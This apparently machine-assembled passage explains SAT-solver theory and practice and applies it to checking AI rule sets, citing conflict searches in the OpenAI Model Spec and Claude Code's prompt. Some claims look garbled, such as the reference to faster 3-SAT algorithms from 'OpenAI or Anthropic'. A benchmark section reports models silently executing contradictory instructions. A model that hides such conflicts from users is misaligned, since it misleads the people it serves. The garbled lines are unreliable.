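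For any fixed k and t, the algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the formula's length. It either finds a strong set that reduces the incidence graph's treewidth to at most t, or proves that no such set has k terms or fewer. The set it finds may have up to 2ᵏ terms. If k is 3, that is at most 8 terms and 256 runs, but if k is 10, it could be 1,024 terms, which would require far too many runs.

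*Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for the case where the remaining graph has no loops, as in the grid example. Its running time is linear in the length of the rules but doubly exponential in k. If the hidden constant is 1, the doubly exponential factor is about 4 billion for k = 5 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for k = 6. The paper also proves that an algorithm whose running time grew substantially more slowly with k would yield a faster 3-SAT algorithm than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

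Another approach is to allow many key terms as long as they interact in a simple pattern. *Backdoor Treewidth for SAT* (Ganian, Ramanujan and Szeider, 2017) illustrates this with the chain (x₁ ∨ x₂), (x₂ ∨ x₃), and so on. With 200 terms, the smallest Horn backdoor set has 100, for example all the even-numbered ones. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of their values is impossible but unnecessary, because x₂ affects x₆ only through x₄.

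Backdoor treewidth measures this. When the key terms are removed, the remaining terms link the rules into groups. In a graph of the key terms, two terms are joined if they both occur in the same group. The backdoor treewidth is the smallest treewidth this graph can have over all choices of key terms. It is 1 for the chain. Ganian and colleagues proved that SAT is fixed-parameter tractable in backdoor treewidth for Horn, anti-Horn and two-literal rules, so a checker can handle a hundred local choices without trying all their combinations.

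### Young's advice on writing rules

Young recommends designing constitutions this way, with modular principles that overlap as little as possible and directives that resemble Horn clauses, so that checking the directives is like watching "a chain of falling dominoes". Young adds that the comparison is structural and isn't a proposal to build AI systems from huge trees of if-then statements.

Following this advice strictly would let the consistency check run in linear time. It would also give a consistent constitution a natural default interpretation, in which a term has reading 1 only if the rules force it. But if reading 1 is the strict reading, the default is the most permissive interpretation, so the constitution's writers would have to choose carefully which reading to label 1.

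But many ordinary instructions aren't Horn rules, which can have at most one positive literal. "If a request is unclear, either ask or refuse" becomes (¬c ∨ a ∨ f), which has two. Even "give the dose unless the user is a minor" has two, since it becomes (m ∨ d).

Relabeling a term as its opposite can sometimes fix this. If the term is "adult" instead of "minor", the rule about doses becomes (¬adult ∨ d), which is Horn. Gaspers and Szeider note that if some choice of labels makes the whole rule set Horn, a computer can find one in polynomial time.

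But no choice of labels works for the rule "answer, ask or refuse, and do only one of them". The clause that requires at least one of the three has three positive literals, so at least two of them would need new labels. The clause that forbids doing both of those would then have two positive literals. An author could write "ask, and refuse if the user doesn't reply", but then the assistant couldn't refuse immediately.

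Such sacrifices are rarely necessary, because a few exceptions add little work. A rule with two positive literals adds at most one key term, so a constitution with a dozen such rules and otherwise only Horn rules needs at most 2¹² = 4,096 quick runs. A modular constitution can contain even more exceptions and still be quick to check, because a checker can handle them section by section.

Young also expects a model trained on a tractable constitution to learn simpler and more predictable behaviour, and one trained on a tangled constitution to learn brittle heuristics that fail in unusual cases. The paper reports no experiment to test this claim about learning. The NP-completeness proof doesn't support it either, because judging responses in training is closer to a compliance check.

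## Industrial satisfiability problems

The best evidence that NP-complete problems can be easy in practice comes from engineers who check chips and software with SAT solvers. Zulkoski (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing CDCL-based SAT Solvers*, notes that modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables and clauses. Young's theorem would matter little to people who write constitutions and system prompts if those documents translated into formulas of the same kind.

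Many industrial formulas describe circuits. A tool gives each wire a variable, which is true when the wire carries a 1. An AND gate, whose output z is 1 exactly when its inputs x and y are both 1, becomes (¬z ∨ x) ∧ (¬z ∨ y) ∧ (z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y). An inverter, whose output z is the opposite of its input x, becomes (z ∨ x) ∧ (¬z ∨ ¬x).

To look for a bug, the tool makes one copy of the circuit for each tick of its clock, connects each copy's memory to the next copy's, and adds a clause that is true only if something goes wrong at one of the ticks. A satisfying assignment is then a sequence of inputs that triggers the bug. If no such assignment exists, the circuit is safe for that many ticks. A circuit with 20,000 gates, followed for 50 ticks, produces about a million variables.

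These formulas don't belong to an easy class, because they mix Horn rules, such as those for the first gate, with two-literal rules that aren't Horn, such as (z ∨ x).

### How a CDCL solver works

Nearly all the solvers that do well on industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They combine unit propagation with guesses, and add a new clause whenever their guesses lead to a contradiction. Take a formula with five variables and seven clauses:

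1. (a ∨ b)
2. (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)
3. (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c)
4. (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d)
5. (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)
6. (¬a ∨ c ∨ e)
7. (¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬e)

A solver might go through these steps:

- **Decide.** No clause has just one literal, so propagation can't start. The solver guesses that a is true, then b, then c.
- **Propagate.** Because a and c are true, clause 4 forces d to be true.
- **Meet a conflict.** Clause 5 is now false.
- **Learn.** The conflict came from a and c alone, so they can't both be true. The solver records this as clause 8, (¬a ∨ ¬c).
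- **Jump back.** The guess about b had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver therefore undoes both c and b and returns to the point where it had set only a. Clause 8 now forces c to be false.

With a true and c false, clause 6 forces e to be true, which makes clause 7 false. This time a is the only guess, so the solver learns clause 9, (¬a), and undoes the guess. Clause 9 makes a false, clause 1 makes b true, clause 2 makes c true, and clause 3 is then false. The solver has no guesses left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver ruled out all 32 assignments after three conflicts.

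The saving comes from the learned clauses. Clause 8 alone rules out a quarter of all assignments, including many that the solver never tried. A two-literal clause rules out the same fraction of assignments in a formula with a million variables.

Solvers also restart from time to time, undoing all their guesses but keeping the clauses they have learned. They can then guess in a different order, usually starting with variables from recent conflicts. Zulkoski and colleagues compared three restart policies on 2,145 formulas from a software-testing tool. A solver that never restarted took 18.1 seconds on average and met about 256,000 conflicts. With its usual policy it took 8.6 seconds, and when it restarted after every conflict it took 6.1 seconds and met about 50,000. The researchers don't expect constant restarts to be best for every kind of formula.

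### Proofs that a computer can check

If a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, anyone can check the assignment it returns. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust, because a bug could have made the solver miss a solution. But the clauses the solver learned can serve as a proof that no solution exists. For the example above, the proof consists of clause 8, clause 9 and the final contradiction.

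A separate program checks each line by assuming the opposite and propagating. To check clause 8, it sets a and c to true. Clause 4 then forces d to be true, which violates clause 5, so a and c can't both be true. To check clause 9, it sets a to true, and clauses 8, 6 and 7 lead to a contradiction. The checker doesn't have to guess, and it doesn't need information about how the solver chose its guesses.

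The annual SAT Competition requires these proofs of unsatisfiability in its main track. Its *Output Format* lists several proof checkers that have themselves been proved correct. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that an unsatisfiable formula counts as unsolved if the checker exceeds its limit of 45,000 seconds, compared with 5,000 for the solver. Checking usually takes about as long as solving.

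The proofs would be useful for rule sets too. In the uniqueness check, the solver's second search has to show that no valid interpretation gives a safety term a different reading. If a developer published the formula and the proof, an outside auditor could confirm the result without trusting the developer's software. The auditor would still have to judge whether the formula translates the rules faithfully.

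When a solver settles a formula quickly, the proof it produces can't be very long, because the solver had to write it in that time.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 competition, 26 sequential solvers each attempted 400 formulas. Codel and colleagues report that the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of them (82%), finding 173 satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable. The best parallel solver, MallobSat, solved 337 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula.

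SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news report from a research group in Karlsruhe, gives the winning scores for 2026:

| Track | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | 200 seconds | 301 |

The group doesn't give the total number of formulas, and the rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed between 300 and 600, so the scores can't show whether solvers improved on the previous year. They do suggest that extra hardware helps little with the remaining formulas. The cloud solver settled one more formula than the parallel solver, although it could use up to 160,000 core-seconds on each, five times the parallel solver's limit.

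### Guarantees and correlations

Nobody has fully explained why CDCL solvers do so well on industrial formulas. Most researchers suspect that these formulas have hidden structure that random formulas lack, and they have proposed many ways to measure it.

For some of these measures, such as treewidth and the size of a strong backdoor set, there are algorithms that provably run fast when the measure is small. Other measures only correlate with speed. They take typical values in industrial formulas and help predict how long a solver will need, but no theorem rules out a slow formula with a good value. In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues call the two kinds rigorous and correlative, and say that no proposed measure has been shown to be both strongly rigorous and strongly correlative for a large share of industrial formulas.

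Szeider labels the two approaches "causation" and "correlation". The first label slightly overstates what that approach shows, since a guarantee for one algorithm doesn't explain the speed of another. The table method for treewidth would be fast on a formula with treewidth 5, but a CDCL solver doesn't build those tables, so it might be fast on the same formula for a different reason.

Circuits show how weak the guarantee from a backdoor set can be in practice. Given a circuit's starting state and its inputs at every tick, unit propagation can determine the value of every other wire, so the starting state and inputs form a strong backdoor set. But a circuit with 32 input wires has 1,600 input values over 50 ticks, and no one can try 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations. If a solver settles the formula, this backdoor set can't fully explain its success.

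### The treewidth of industrial formulas

In *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, Mateescu (2011) tested whether treewidth explains why solvers succeed, using the 292 industrial formulas from the 2009 SAT Competition. Five were too large to process. Computing the exact treewidth of the other 287 was infeasible, so Mateescu calculated a lower and an upper bound for each.

To find the lower bound, Mateescu's program repeatedly picked the point with the fewest neighbours, recorded how many it had, and merged it into one of them. The largest number recorded is a lower bound because a graph's treewidth is at least the smallest number of neighbours any of its points has, and merging neighbouring points never raises the treewidth. For the upper bound, the program used the greedy rule of removing the point with the fewest neighbours first.

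Mateescu then compared the treewidth bounds with the solving times of precosat, the winner of that year's competition. Some formulas that precosat couldn't solve in 10,000 seconds certainly had lower treewidth than others it did solve, because their upper bounds were smaller than the others' lower bounds. Among the solved formulas, the bounds hardly changed with solving time, and a few that precosat solved quickly had very high lower bounds.

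Preprocessing provides similar evidence. Before they start, competitive solvers usually simplify a formula by eliminating variables whose removal doesn't make it much longer. Mateescu found that this step slightly raised the lower bounds on treewidth, because it leaves fewer variables with more connections between them. Solvers therefore benefit from a step that tends to make the graph less like a tree.

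This is consistent with the theorem about treewidth, because table-based methods are infeasible at a treewidth of 200 as well as at 2,000. Mateescu's comparison shows that treewidth doesn't explain why CDCL solvers can solve some formulas with such large treewidths and not others.

### Testing the measures together

Zulkoski and colleagues compared several measures on 7,085 formulas. These included 1,238 application formulas from the competitions of 2009 to 2014, 753 crafted formulas, which mostly encode mathematical puzzles, and 4,968 "Agile" formulas from a single software-testing tool, SAGE. They ran MapleCOMSPS, the winner of the 2016 main track, on each formula and fitted statistical models to the logarithm of its solving time.

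One measure was the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. In a rule set, the backbone consists of the terms that have the same value in every valid interpretation, so a consistent rule set passes the uniqueness check exactly when its backbone includes every safety term. Zulkoski and colleagues computed the backbone for 218 application formulas and found that it contained 64% of the variables on average.

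The table shows how much of the variation in solving time each model accounted for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Every model except the one in the last row also used the numbers of variables and clauses.

| Measure | Application | Crafted | Agile | Application formulas used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1,237 |
| Weak backdoor sets | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 299 |
| Treewidth (upper bound) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 1,180 |
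| Community structure | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 982 |
| Backdoor sets with learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 420 |
| Backbone | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 218 |
| Best mix of five features | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 420 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each measure could be computed only for some of the formulas. Still, no single measure accounts for even a fifth of the variation among application formulas, and the best combination of measures leaves 71% unexplained. Many of the values are only upper bounds, so better algorithms for computing them might reveal stronger correlations.

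For the Agile formulas, size alone accounts for 84% of the variation, probably because they all come from one tool and resemble one another. Size is almost useless as a predictor for application formulas from many sources.

### Communities of variables

A formula's variables can form communities, which are groups connected mostly among themselves, like groups of friends in a social network. A standard measure of this structure is modularity. To calculate it, we divide the formula's graph into communities and take the share of lines that stay inside them, then subtract the share we would expect if the lines were random but each point kept the same number of them.

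The furniture shop's original prompt, for example, has an interaction graph with eleven lines. If {a, b, c, d, e} and {f, g, h} are the communities, ten of the lines stay inside. The first group has 15 of the 22 line ends and the second has 7, so the modularity of this division is

10/11 − (15/22)² − (7/22)² ≈ 0.34

The modularity of a graph is the highest value that any division achieves. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but fast methods usually find a good one.

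In *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016) measured the modularity of nearly all 300 industrial formulas from the 2013 competition. They gave clauses equal weight so that long clauses didn't dominate the graph. Most families of formulas had a modularity of around 0.8, while values above 0.7 are rare in other networks. One family of hardware formulas reached 0.97. The hardest kind of random 3-SAT formulas scored only 0.15 to 0.19. The main exception among the industrial formulas was a family from cryptography, at 0.24.

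The clauses that solvers learn often connect different communities, which suggests that solvers don't deal with one community at a time. Ansótegui and colleagues kept the original division of each formula and added the clauses a solver had learned after 100,000 conflicts. For planning problems, the modularity of that division fell from 0.85 to 0.42. A new division of the enlarged formula still reached 0.83, so the formula still had community structure, but the boundaries had moved.

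Li and colleagues extended this idea to communities that contain smaller communities, as a chip contains modules made of smaller modules. They calculated 49 features for each of 10,869 formulas of five kinds, including the size of the smallest communities and the number of lines between communities. A program trained on these features distinguished the five kinds with 99% accuracy. Another program's predictions accounted for about 84% of the variation in solving times.

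That is far better than the 29% that Zulkoski and colleagues reached, but Li and colleagues used a more flexible statistical method and many more features, some of which don't concern communities. They also left out all formulas that the solver failed to settle in 5,000 seconds or settled almost instantly, which reduced the sample to 1,880. Their model therefore can't show what separates the formulas the solver can settle from those it can't. It was also much less accurate for cryptography, where it accounted for only 48% of the variation.

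An experiment with artificial formulas gives some evidence that the features themselves affect solving time. When Li and colleagues made the smallest communities larger and kept the other features fixed, solving times increased. The same happened when they added levels or divided each community into more parts.

Li and colleagues proved that very good values of these features rule out large expanders, which are graphs where every group of points has many lines to the rest. Most proofs that a formula is hard for CDCL solvers rely on expanders, so this removes the usual source of hardness. They couldn't prove that good values guarantee fast solving, and they could still construct hard formulas when they restricted only some of the features.

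### A hard part inside a tidy formula

High modularity alone does not guarantee that a formula is easy to solve. Mull, Fremont and Seshia showed this in 2016 with a large family of formulas that, according to Li and colleagues, have high modularity but need exponentially long proofs of unsatisfiability.

A simpler construction shows how this can happen. If a graph has k separate parts with equally many lines, dividing it into those parts gives a modularity of 1 − 1/k. Suppose we combine one very hard formula with 99 easy ones that share no variables with it and have graphs of the same size. The combined formula has a modularity of at least 0.99, and its satisfiability is at least as hard to decide as that of the hard formula alone.

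This matters for Young's advice to write constitutions in modules. A constitution divided into a hundred separate sections is easy to check only if every section is easy to check. The combined formula's treewidth would reveal a single hard section, whereas modularity is an average and can hide it.

### The pigeonhole formulas

CDCL solvers fail on some small formulas whose answer a person can see at once. The most famous are the pigeonhole formulas, which state that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with at most one in each.

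Suppose a clinic's booking assistant has two instructions: "Give every patient on this morning's list an appointment" and "Never give two patients the same appointment". There are eleven patients and ten appointments. Let pᵢⱼ be true if patient i gets appointment j. The formula then has 110 variables and two kinds of clauses:

- For each patient, a clause with ten literals requires at least one appointment: (pᵢ₁ ∨ pᵢ₂ ∨ … ∨ pᵢ₁₀).
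- For each appointment and each pair of patients, a two-literal clause forbids them to share it: (¬pᵢⱼ ∨ ¬pₖⱼ).

That makes 11 + 10 × 55 = 561 clauses. Together they are unsatisfiable, because eleven patients don't fit into ten appointments. But a CDCL solver doesn't count patients and appointments; it assigns appointments one patient at a time until it runs out. The clause it learns from the conflict rules out some of these arrangements but doesn't capture the general reason for the failure.

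Armin Haken proved in 1985 that no better choice of guesses can avoid this. His theorem is about resolution, which combines two clauses and cancels a variable. From (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), it derives (A ∨ B). In the five-variable example, resolution turns clauses 4 and 5 into clause 8 by cancelling d. Resolution can derive every clause that a CDCL solver learns, so whenever the solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, its run contains a resolution proof. Haken showed that for n holes, every resolution proof has at least cⁿ clauses, for some constant c greater than 1. The solver's running time must therefore grow exponentially, however it guesses, learns and restarts.

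Haken's theorem doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, unlike the claim that NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time. It would remain true even if P equalled NP, and the refutations of ETH in October 2026 didn't affect it.

The theorem shows a weakness in one method of proof, but the problem itself is easy. A program that can add inequalities needs only 21 of them for the clinic. Eleven require each patient to have at least one appointment, which gives at least eleven bookings, and the other ten limit each appointment to one patient, which gives at most ten. Swapping two patients leaves the formula unchanged, so another remedy is to use a program that detects such symmetries and adds clauses to exclude the duplicate cases before the CDCL solver starts. The winner of the 2026 main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines a CDCL solver with a tool of this kind.

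Zulkoski and colleagues note that many crafted formulas are much smaller than industrial ones but often very hard for CDCL solvers. The same is true of some small random formulas. Solvers that can handle a million variables from a chip may therefore not be able to handle a few thousand from somewhere else. The clinic's two ordinary rules also show that a hard pattern doesn't require strange instructions.

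### How the benchmarks are chosen

The 2025 winner solved 82% of the competition's formulas, but solvers may handle a different share of industrial problems in general, because some of the formulas were chosen by difficulty. According to the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, each team in the main track must submit 20 new formulas. At least ten of them must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute to settle, and the team's own solver no more than an hour. The competition applied this rule in 2025, when 184 of the 400 formulas were new.

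The rule excludes many easy formulas, which makes solvers look worse, and many that are far too hard to solve, which makes them look better. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The organisers also include formulas that no one has solved, and their summary gives no known answer for 62 of the 2025 formulas.

A less visible selection probably happens before the competition. An engineer whose formula takes too long may rewrite it, check a smaller part of the circuit, or stop using SAT solvers. Formulas from abandoned attempts are less likely to reach a public collection. Solver developers also test their ideas on formulas from past competitions, so their programs improve most on the kinds of formula that people already submit.

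The results also depend heavily on where the formulas come from. The data that Li and colleagues give for their five classes show how many formulas one CDCL solver, MapleSAT, settled within 5,000 seconds:

| Source | Formulas | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Software testing (Agile) | 855 | 99% |
| Hardware and software verification | 2,934 | 87% |
| Random | 1,161 | 43% |
| Crafted | 1,016 | 39% |
| Cryptography | 4,903 | 29% |

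These percentages depend on selection too, because Li and colleagues generated some of the formulas and could make them larger or smaller. Some of the cryptography formulas encode the problem of finding an input that produces a given SHA-256 output. SHA-256 was designed to make this infeasible, so these formulas should be hard to solve even though they come from a practical application.

Selection can't fully explain the success of SAT solvers, however. Chip designers don't choose their circuits to suit a solver, and the formulas used to verify those circuits are often enormous. A solver that had to search most of the assignments would fail on nearly all of these formulas.

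### From circuits to instructions

All five classes in the table contain instances of the same NP-complete problem, yet one solver settled between 29% and 99% of them, depending on the class. Worst-case hardness therefore poorly predicts how a solver will perform on formulas from a particular source. Young's theorem restates the same hardness result, so it is no better at predicting how a solver will perform on constitutions.

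Rule sets may not resemble circuits, which have features that prose may lack. Each gate's output follows from its inputs, so the circuit's inputs determine most of the variables in the formula. The reading of an ambiguous term such as "refund" doesn't usually follow from the reading of another, such as "customer". Engineers also build circuits from modules with few connections between them, whereas a principle such as "avoid harm" can affect every other rule in a constitution.

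Not all of these differences make rule sets harder to check. When terms have a lot of freedom, there may be many valid interpretations, and a solver can find one quickly. This freedom also makes the rule set likely to fail the uniqueness check, but a solver can establish that quickly too, by finding two interpretations that disagree. Rule sets are difficult to check when they have so many conflicting demands that few or no interpretations are valid.

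Rule sets would also be much smaller than industrial formulas. A long constitution might have a few thousand ambiguous terms, but is unlikely to have a million. Small size doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy to solve, however, as the pigeonhole formulas show. Rules that allocate a limited number of places or set quotas therefore deserve particular attention, and a checker that can count would suit them better than a plain CDCL solver.

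Zulkoski points out that the same problem can be represented as a formula in many ways, and that the choice can greatly affect how long a solver takes. If the solver is too slow on one translation of the rules, the developer can try another.

A developer with a single constitution can run a solver with a time limit without knowing why solvers are fast. If the solver finishes, its answer comes with an assignment or a proof that anyone can check, whatever the formula's treewidth or modularity. But a correlation measured on circuits doesn't justify promising to check every customer's prompt. That promise would require a theorem and limits on the prompts.

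Solving times were easy to predict for the Agile formulas, a set of thousands from one tool, even though the same predictors failed on formulas from mixed sources. If a company's prompts all follow a similar template, the formulas translated from them might have equally predictable solving times. The company could test this by translating a few hundred prompts and timing a solver on the resulting formulas, without assuming that they resemble circuits.

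## Published AI instruction sets and tests with many constraints

Nobody seems to have translated a published constitution or system prompt into a formula and run a solver on it. But several researchers have searched such documents for conflicting rules, and others have tested how well models follow many rules at once. Their studies offer some evidence about the structure of real rule sets, although none was designed to measure it.

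### Conflicts in the OpenAI Model Spec

The OpenAI Model Spec is a long public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Each section has one of five authority levels, and rules at a higher level override those at a lower one. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a tool they call VeriSpec to search the release of 18 August 2026 for inconsistencies.

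Xie and colleagues first had to divide the prose into rules. OpenAI had marked 279 passages with short codes, nearly all of which point to a principle. They used an AI coding agent to mark 126 more, for a total of 405 rules. VeriSpec records each rule's authority level, the condition under which it applies and the behaviour it requires. One rule, for example, applies when the assistant has to transform a text, and requires it to change only what it was asked to change. The conditions and requirements stay in English, because a formal language might blur distinctions such as that between "must" and "should". VeriSpec also keeps the examples, exceptions and advice on trade-offs that help to interpret each rule.

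The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs, but the rules in most pairs are unrelated. VeriSpec therefore sorts the rules into 45 topics and builds a graph with one point for each rule in each of its topics, 625 points in all. It draws lines only between rules at the same authority level. There are 2,903 lines between rules on the same topic, and 5,345 between rules that share a subsection or an example, or refer to each other. Some pairs may have both kinds of line, so at most 4% of all pairs of points are connected, and a point has at most 26 neighbours on average. VeriSpec uses this graph to form 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.

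A language model, Claude Opus 5, then reads each group five times and looks for two rules that conflict. It may report a pair only if it can describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no reply satisfies both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict. Two reviewers judged each report. Xie and colleagues also tried simpler methods with the same language model:

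| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document, one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document, coding agent | 9 | 0 |
| Text of each section, with justification | 10 | 1 |
| Rules of each section, with justification | 8 | 1 |
| Groups from the graph, no justification | 221 | 3 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 |

When the language model didn't have to justify its reports, it reported 221 conflicts between rules, and the reviewers confirmed only three. Most of the others weren't real conflicts, because the document contained an exception or an example that resolved them, or because some reply would have satisfied both rules.

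One of the five conflicts that VeriSpec found concerns code. Suppose a user submits a program with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. The assistant must either leave the error, which breaks the rule that code meant for use should run, or fix it, which changes something the user didn't ask it to change. In another case, a developer wants a bare translation of a sentence that calls Canberra the capital of New Zealand. The assistant has to translate without comment but also point out false premises. The Model Spec's developers responded positively to all five reports and began to discuss them internally.

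These conflicts don't quite show that the Model Spec fails Young's consistency check, which looks for any interpretation that satisfies all the rules. VeriSpec instead uses the most natural interpretation and searches for a situation in which two rules clash. This is closer to the pharmacy's problem of whether a permissible reply exists in every situation. Reading "false premise" to exclude sentences submitted for translation, for example, would remove the Canberra conflict.

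The Model Spec may also contain more conflicts than these five, because VeriSpec never compared most pairs of rules with the same authority level. There are 27,589 such pairs, and the 32 groups, with at most 26 rules each, cover at most 10,400 pairs. The rules in the skipped pairs mostly concern different topics, so conflicts between them should be rarer, but nobody has measured how many conflicts VeriSpec missed.

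### Contradictions in a coding agent's prompt

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) looked for similar problems in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The version studied had 1,490 lines, which Mason divided into 56 blocks. Each block is labelled by subject and by whether it demands, forbids, advises or informs. The method compares blocks two at a time and skips pairs whose labels suggest they have nothing in common.

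Mason found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a tool that keeps a to-do list. The general instructions tell the agent to "ALWAYS use" it, while the instructions for saving code changes and proposing them to others tell it to "NEVER" do so. Thirteen other problems are rules repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording. These are harmless unless someone edits one copy without updating the others.

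Many readers would treat the ban on TodoWrite as an exception to the general rule, so VeriSpec might not have counted it as a conflict. Mason was the only person to label the blocks and the problems, so the study can't show how often the labels are wrong. Mason also had ten language models look for anything of interest in this prompt, and some of them read the prompts of OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI as well. They reported 152 findings, but Mason acknowledged in an October 2026 correction that nobody had recorded a verdict on each finding.

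According to Mason, a simple program could find 20 of the 21 problems by comparing labels, without a language model. This is plausible for contradictions between "always" and "never", though a person still has to supply the labels.

Mason also recorded 49 sessions with Claude Code in March 2026. Within a version, the prompt changed between sessions only in a section with details such as the date and the working folder. A prompt like this should therefore need only one consistency check per version.

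A less direct way to find faults in a specification is to watch how models behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes scenarios that force models to trade off values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had shown in real conversations. According to the summary in *Mind the Gap* (2026), strong disagreement between models was a good predictor of contradictions or ambiguities in the specification. Xie and colleagues object that models may also disagree because their developers trained them differently. The method also misses any contradiction that all the models resolve in the same way.

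### Conflicts that need three rules

VeriSpec and Mason's method both work with pairs of rules, so neither is designed to find a conflict that needs three, though ordinary instructions can produce one. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives the example of a text that must have exactly 50 words and six sentences, with at least ten words in each sentence. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three are not, because six sentences of at least ten words each take at least 60 words.

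VeriSpec's language model processes up to 26 rules at once, so it might detect such a conflict, but it can only report conflicts between pairs of rules. Checking every set of three rules in the Model Spec would mean checking about 11 million sets.

The Claude Code prompt comes close to a conflict of this kind. In planning mode, the agent may not use its file-editing tools, and a general rule forbids it from editing files through the command line instead. The agent can obey both prohibitions by leaving files alone. A conflict would arise only if a third instruction required it to change a file. Mason classifies this as an undeclared dependency between two rules and thinks it is the only one of the 21 problems that a simple program would miss.

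Whether rules conflict can also depend on how often they apply. Gemini CLI must explain each tool call in one sentence before making it and keep its output under three lines. Following both rules is easy when a task takes one tool call but practically impossible when it takes ten.

Tests of whether models notice contradictions have the same limitation. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added conflicts to 100 detailed writing instructions, each between one existing requirement and one new one. For example, an email had to have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, the best models did well, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a measure that combines missed conflicts with false alarms. But when the models had to carry out an instruction with one or two conflicts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned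 the problem only 45% of the time, and GPT-4o replied without mentioning it in 97.5% of cases. Young would have models stop and ask about a conflict, but these models rarely did.

All these studies therefore concern conflicts between two rules. Nobody has searched a published specification for conflicts among three or more, so the studies can't show that such conflicts are rare.

### How one could measure a rule set

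Nobody seems to have published the treewidth or the size of a backdoor set for any AI instruction set. VeriSpec's graph can't replace these measurements, because its points are rules instead of terms, and its lines mostly show that two rules have the same topic or are near each other. All rules with the same topic and authority level are joined to one another, and 12 of these clusters have at least 12 points. The graph's treewidth is therefore at least 11, but that would be true even if no two rules shared an ambiguous term.

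The conflict about computer code shows what a real measurement would involve. Let t mean that the task is to transform a text, u that the reply leaves everything else unchanged, c that it contains code meant for use, v that this code has no syntax errors, and b that the user's code was broken. The conflict then takes three clauses:

(¬t ∨ u) ∧ (¬c ∨ v) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬v)

All three are Horn clauses. If t, c and b are true, unit propagation makes u and v true, which makes the last clause false. The interaction graph has two single edges and a triangle, so its treewidth is 2.

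Only the first two clauses come from the Model Spec. The third is the background fact that broken code can't both stay unchanged and run. That clause has three literals even though only two rules conflict, so a document whose conflicts are all between pairs of rules may not translate into a 2-SAT formula. The formula's treewidth also depends on background facts that aren't in the document.

A full measurement could go like this:

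1. At least two people independently mark the terms in the document and list their readings.
2. They write the rules as clauses, with all the exceptions, and add the background facts that can make rules clash.
3. A program draws the interaction graph and calculates an upper and a lower bound on its treewidth, as Mateescu did for industrial formulas.
4. It searches for small strong backdoor sets.
5. A solver runs the consistency check and the uniqueness check.
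6. The researchers compare the results for the different translations.

The comparison matters because a low treewidth would mean little if another careful translator got a much higher one. Publishing the clauses would also help, so that others could look for missing background facts.

The Model Spec would make a small formula, with about 2,000 variables even if each of its 405 rules added five new terms. Its many exceptions would probably keep it from being a Horn formula. But if many of those exceptions depend on the same few facts, such as whether the user is a minor, those facts could form a small backdoor set.

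### Priority orders

Rule sets often come with an order of priority, like the Model Spec's five authority levels. Suppose every rule has its own rank. A checker can then work out which rules apply in a given situation:

1. Keep the highest rule.
2. Take the next rule, and keep it if some reply satisfies it together with all the rules kept so far. Otherwise, drop it.
3. Repeat until no rules are left.

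This takes n checks for n rules, so a priority order doesn't remove the hardness of checking, but it multiplies the work by at most n. If the rules belong to an easy class, such as Horn rules, each check is easy.

The checker has to compare each rule with the higher-ranked rules it has kept, not with all the higher-ranked ones. Suppose the furniture shop ranks three rules in this order: keep replies under 50 words, quote the full returns policy, never quote legal text. The policy is 200 words long, so the length limit overrides the rule about quoting it. The ban on legal text also conflicts with the quoting rule, but the ban still applies because the checker has already dropped that rule. A checker that only compared pairs would drop the ban by mistake. It would also miss a conflict among three rules where each pair is compatible.

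An order with only a few levels leaves many rules tied. In the Model Spec, about a third of the pairs of rules are tied. Xie and colleagues let the order of authority settle conflicts between rules at different levels.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a finer order of priority, using 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In the programming tasks, the model has to write a short program that follows twelve style instructions, each with its own rank. For example, one instruction may require two-space indentation, and a higher-ranked one may require four. Instructions can conflict only if they concern the same aspect of style, so a few lines of code can determine which ones apply.

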